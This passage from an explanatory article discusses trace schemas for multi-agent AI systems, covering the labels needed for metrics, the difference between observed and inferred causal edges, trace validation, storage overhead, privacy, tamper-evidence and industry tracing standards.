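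| Share of subagents' actions that were useful | Requires labels showing which actions were relevant |
| Share of messages that repeat others | Requires the text or existing labels, because the measure compares meaning |
| Spread of an error | The edges show what came later, but someone must have marked which events were corrupted |

A company could add the missing labels before removing the text. Outside readers would then have to trust labels that they couldn't check.

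Causal edges need particular care. Zhang argues that recorded runs alone generally can't establish the effect of a coordinator's decision to start another agent. The effect is the difference between two expected results:

E[*R* | *G*<sub>≤t</sub>, spawn] − E[*R* | *G*<sub>≤t</sub>, no spawn]

*R* is the team's result and *G*<sub>≤t</sub> is the trace up to the decision. Each run contains only one of the two choices, so estimating the difference requires either comparable runs that took the other choice or strong assumptions. A harness can accurately record that it started an agent because the coordinator requested it, but a causal edge from that decision to a later accident would be an inference. A field for the origin of each edge would distinguish recorded edges from inferred ones.

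The schema also depends on the recorder recognising communication between agents. The recorder would probably have logged the Hugging Face agents' posts in the package repository as tool calls, with no message edges between the agents.

Zhang provides an example trace and a program that checks traces for missing fields, duplicate identifiers, invalid event types, edges to nonexistent events and negative costs. These checks can catch a malformed trace, but not an unrecorded event or a false causal edge.

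### Storage, privacy and tampering

Richer records take more storage, and none of these schemas comes with overhead measurements. The AgentTrace paper gives two reasons to expect low overhead: the system typically writes only two events per successful method call, and it sends them in batches. LEDGER's overhead could be higher. A session with 500 tool calls triggers about 1,000 tool hooks. If the transcript grows steadily to 10 MB and each hook copies all of it, LEDGER will write about 5 GB in total, although only the last copy remains. Running the model that builds the graph adds further overhead.

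Summaries save space but can remove important evidence, such as the agents' inputs in the TraceElephant experiments. Storing each full input once and referring to it from several records would make more sense.

Wang and colleagues recommend protecting private data in these records by collecting less, restricting access, encrypting the records and limiting how long they are kept. They acknowledge that removing material can conflict with proving that a record is complete.

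They also found no mention of protection against later tampering in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared, including AgentTrace. AgentTrace's log files are append-only, but the paper describes no signature or other way to detect a later edit. Wang and colleagues raise the option of protecting a trace's structure cryptographically, so that an auditor could detect deleted or reordered events without seeing the private text. This would suit Zhang's schema well, but the protected structure would also need to include a fingerprint of each stored text. Otherwise, someone could replace the text behind a valid reference. These measures would not correct an inferred link that was wrong when it was recorded.

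### Use outside research

Commercial tools have mainly adopted the operational part of these records. AAIF, an industry foundation for open agent software, reports that the major tracing systems can read OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. AgentTrace can export to these systems, but the conventions' common fields for model and tool calls don't indicate whether a link between two records was observed or inferred.

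The *Observability SDK* from AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, extends OpenTelemetry for teams of agents. It adds measures such as response time for the whole team and the accuracy of task delegation. A recorder can measure response time directly, but a person or another model has to judge delegation accuracy by deciding which agent should have received the task.
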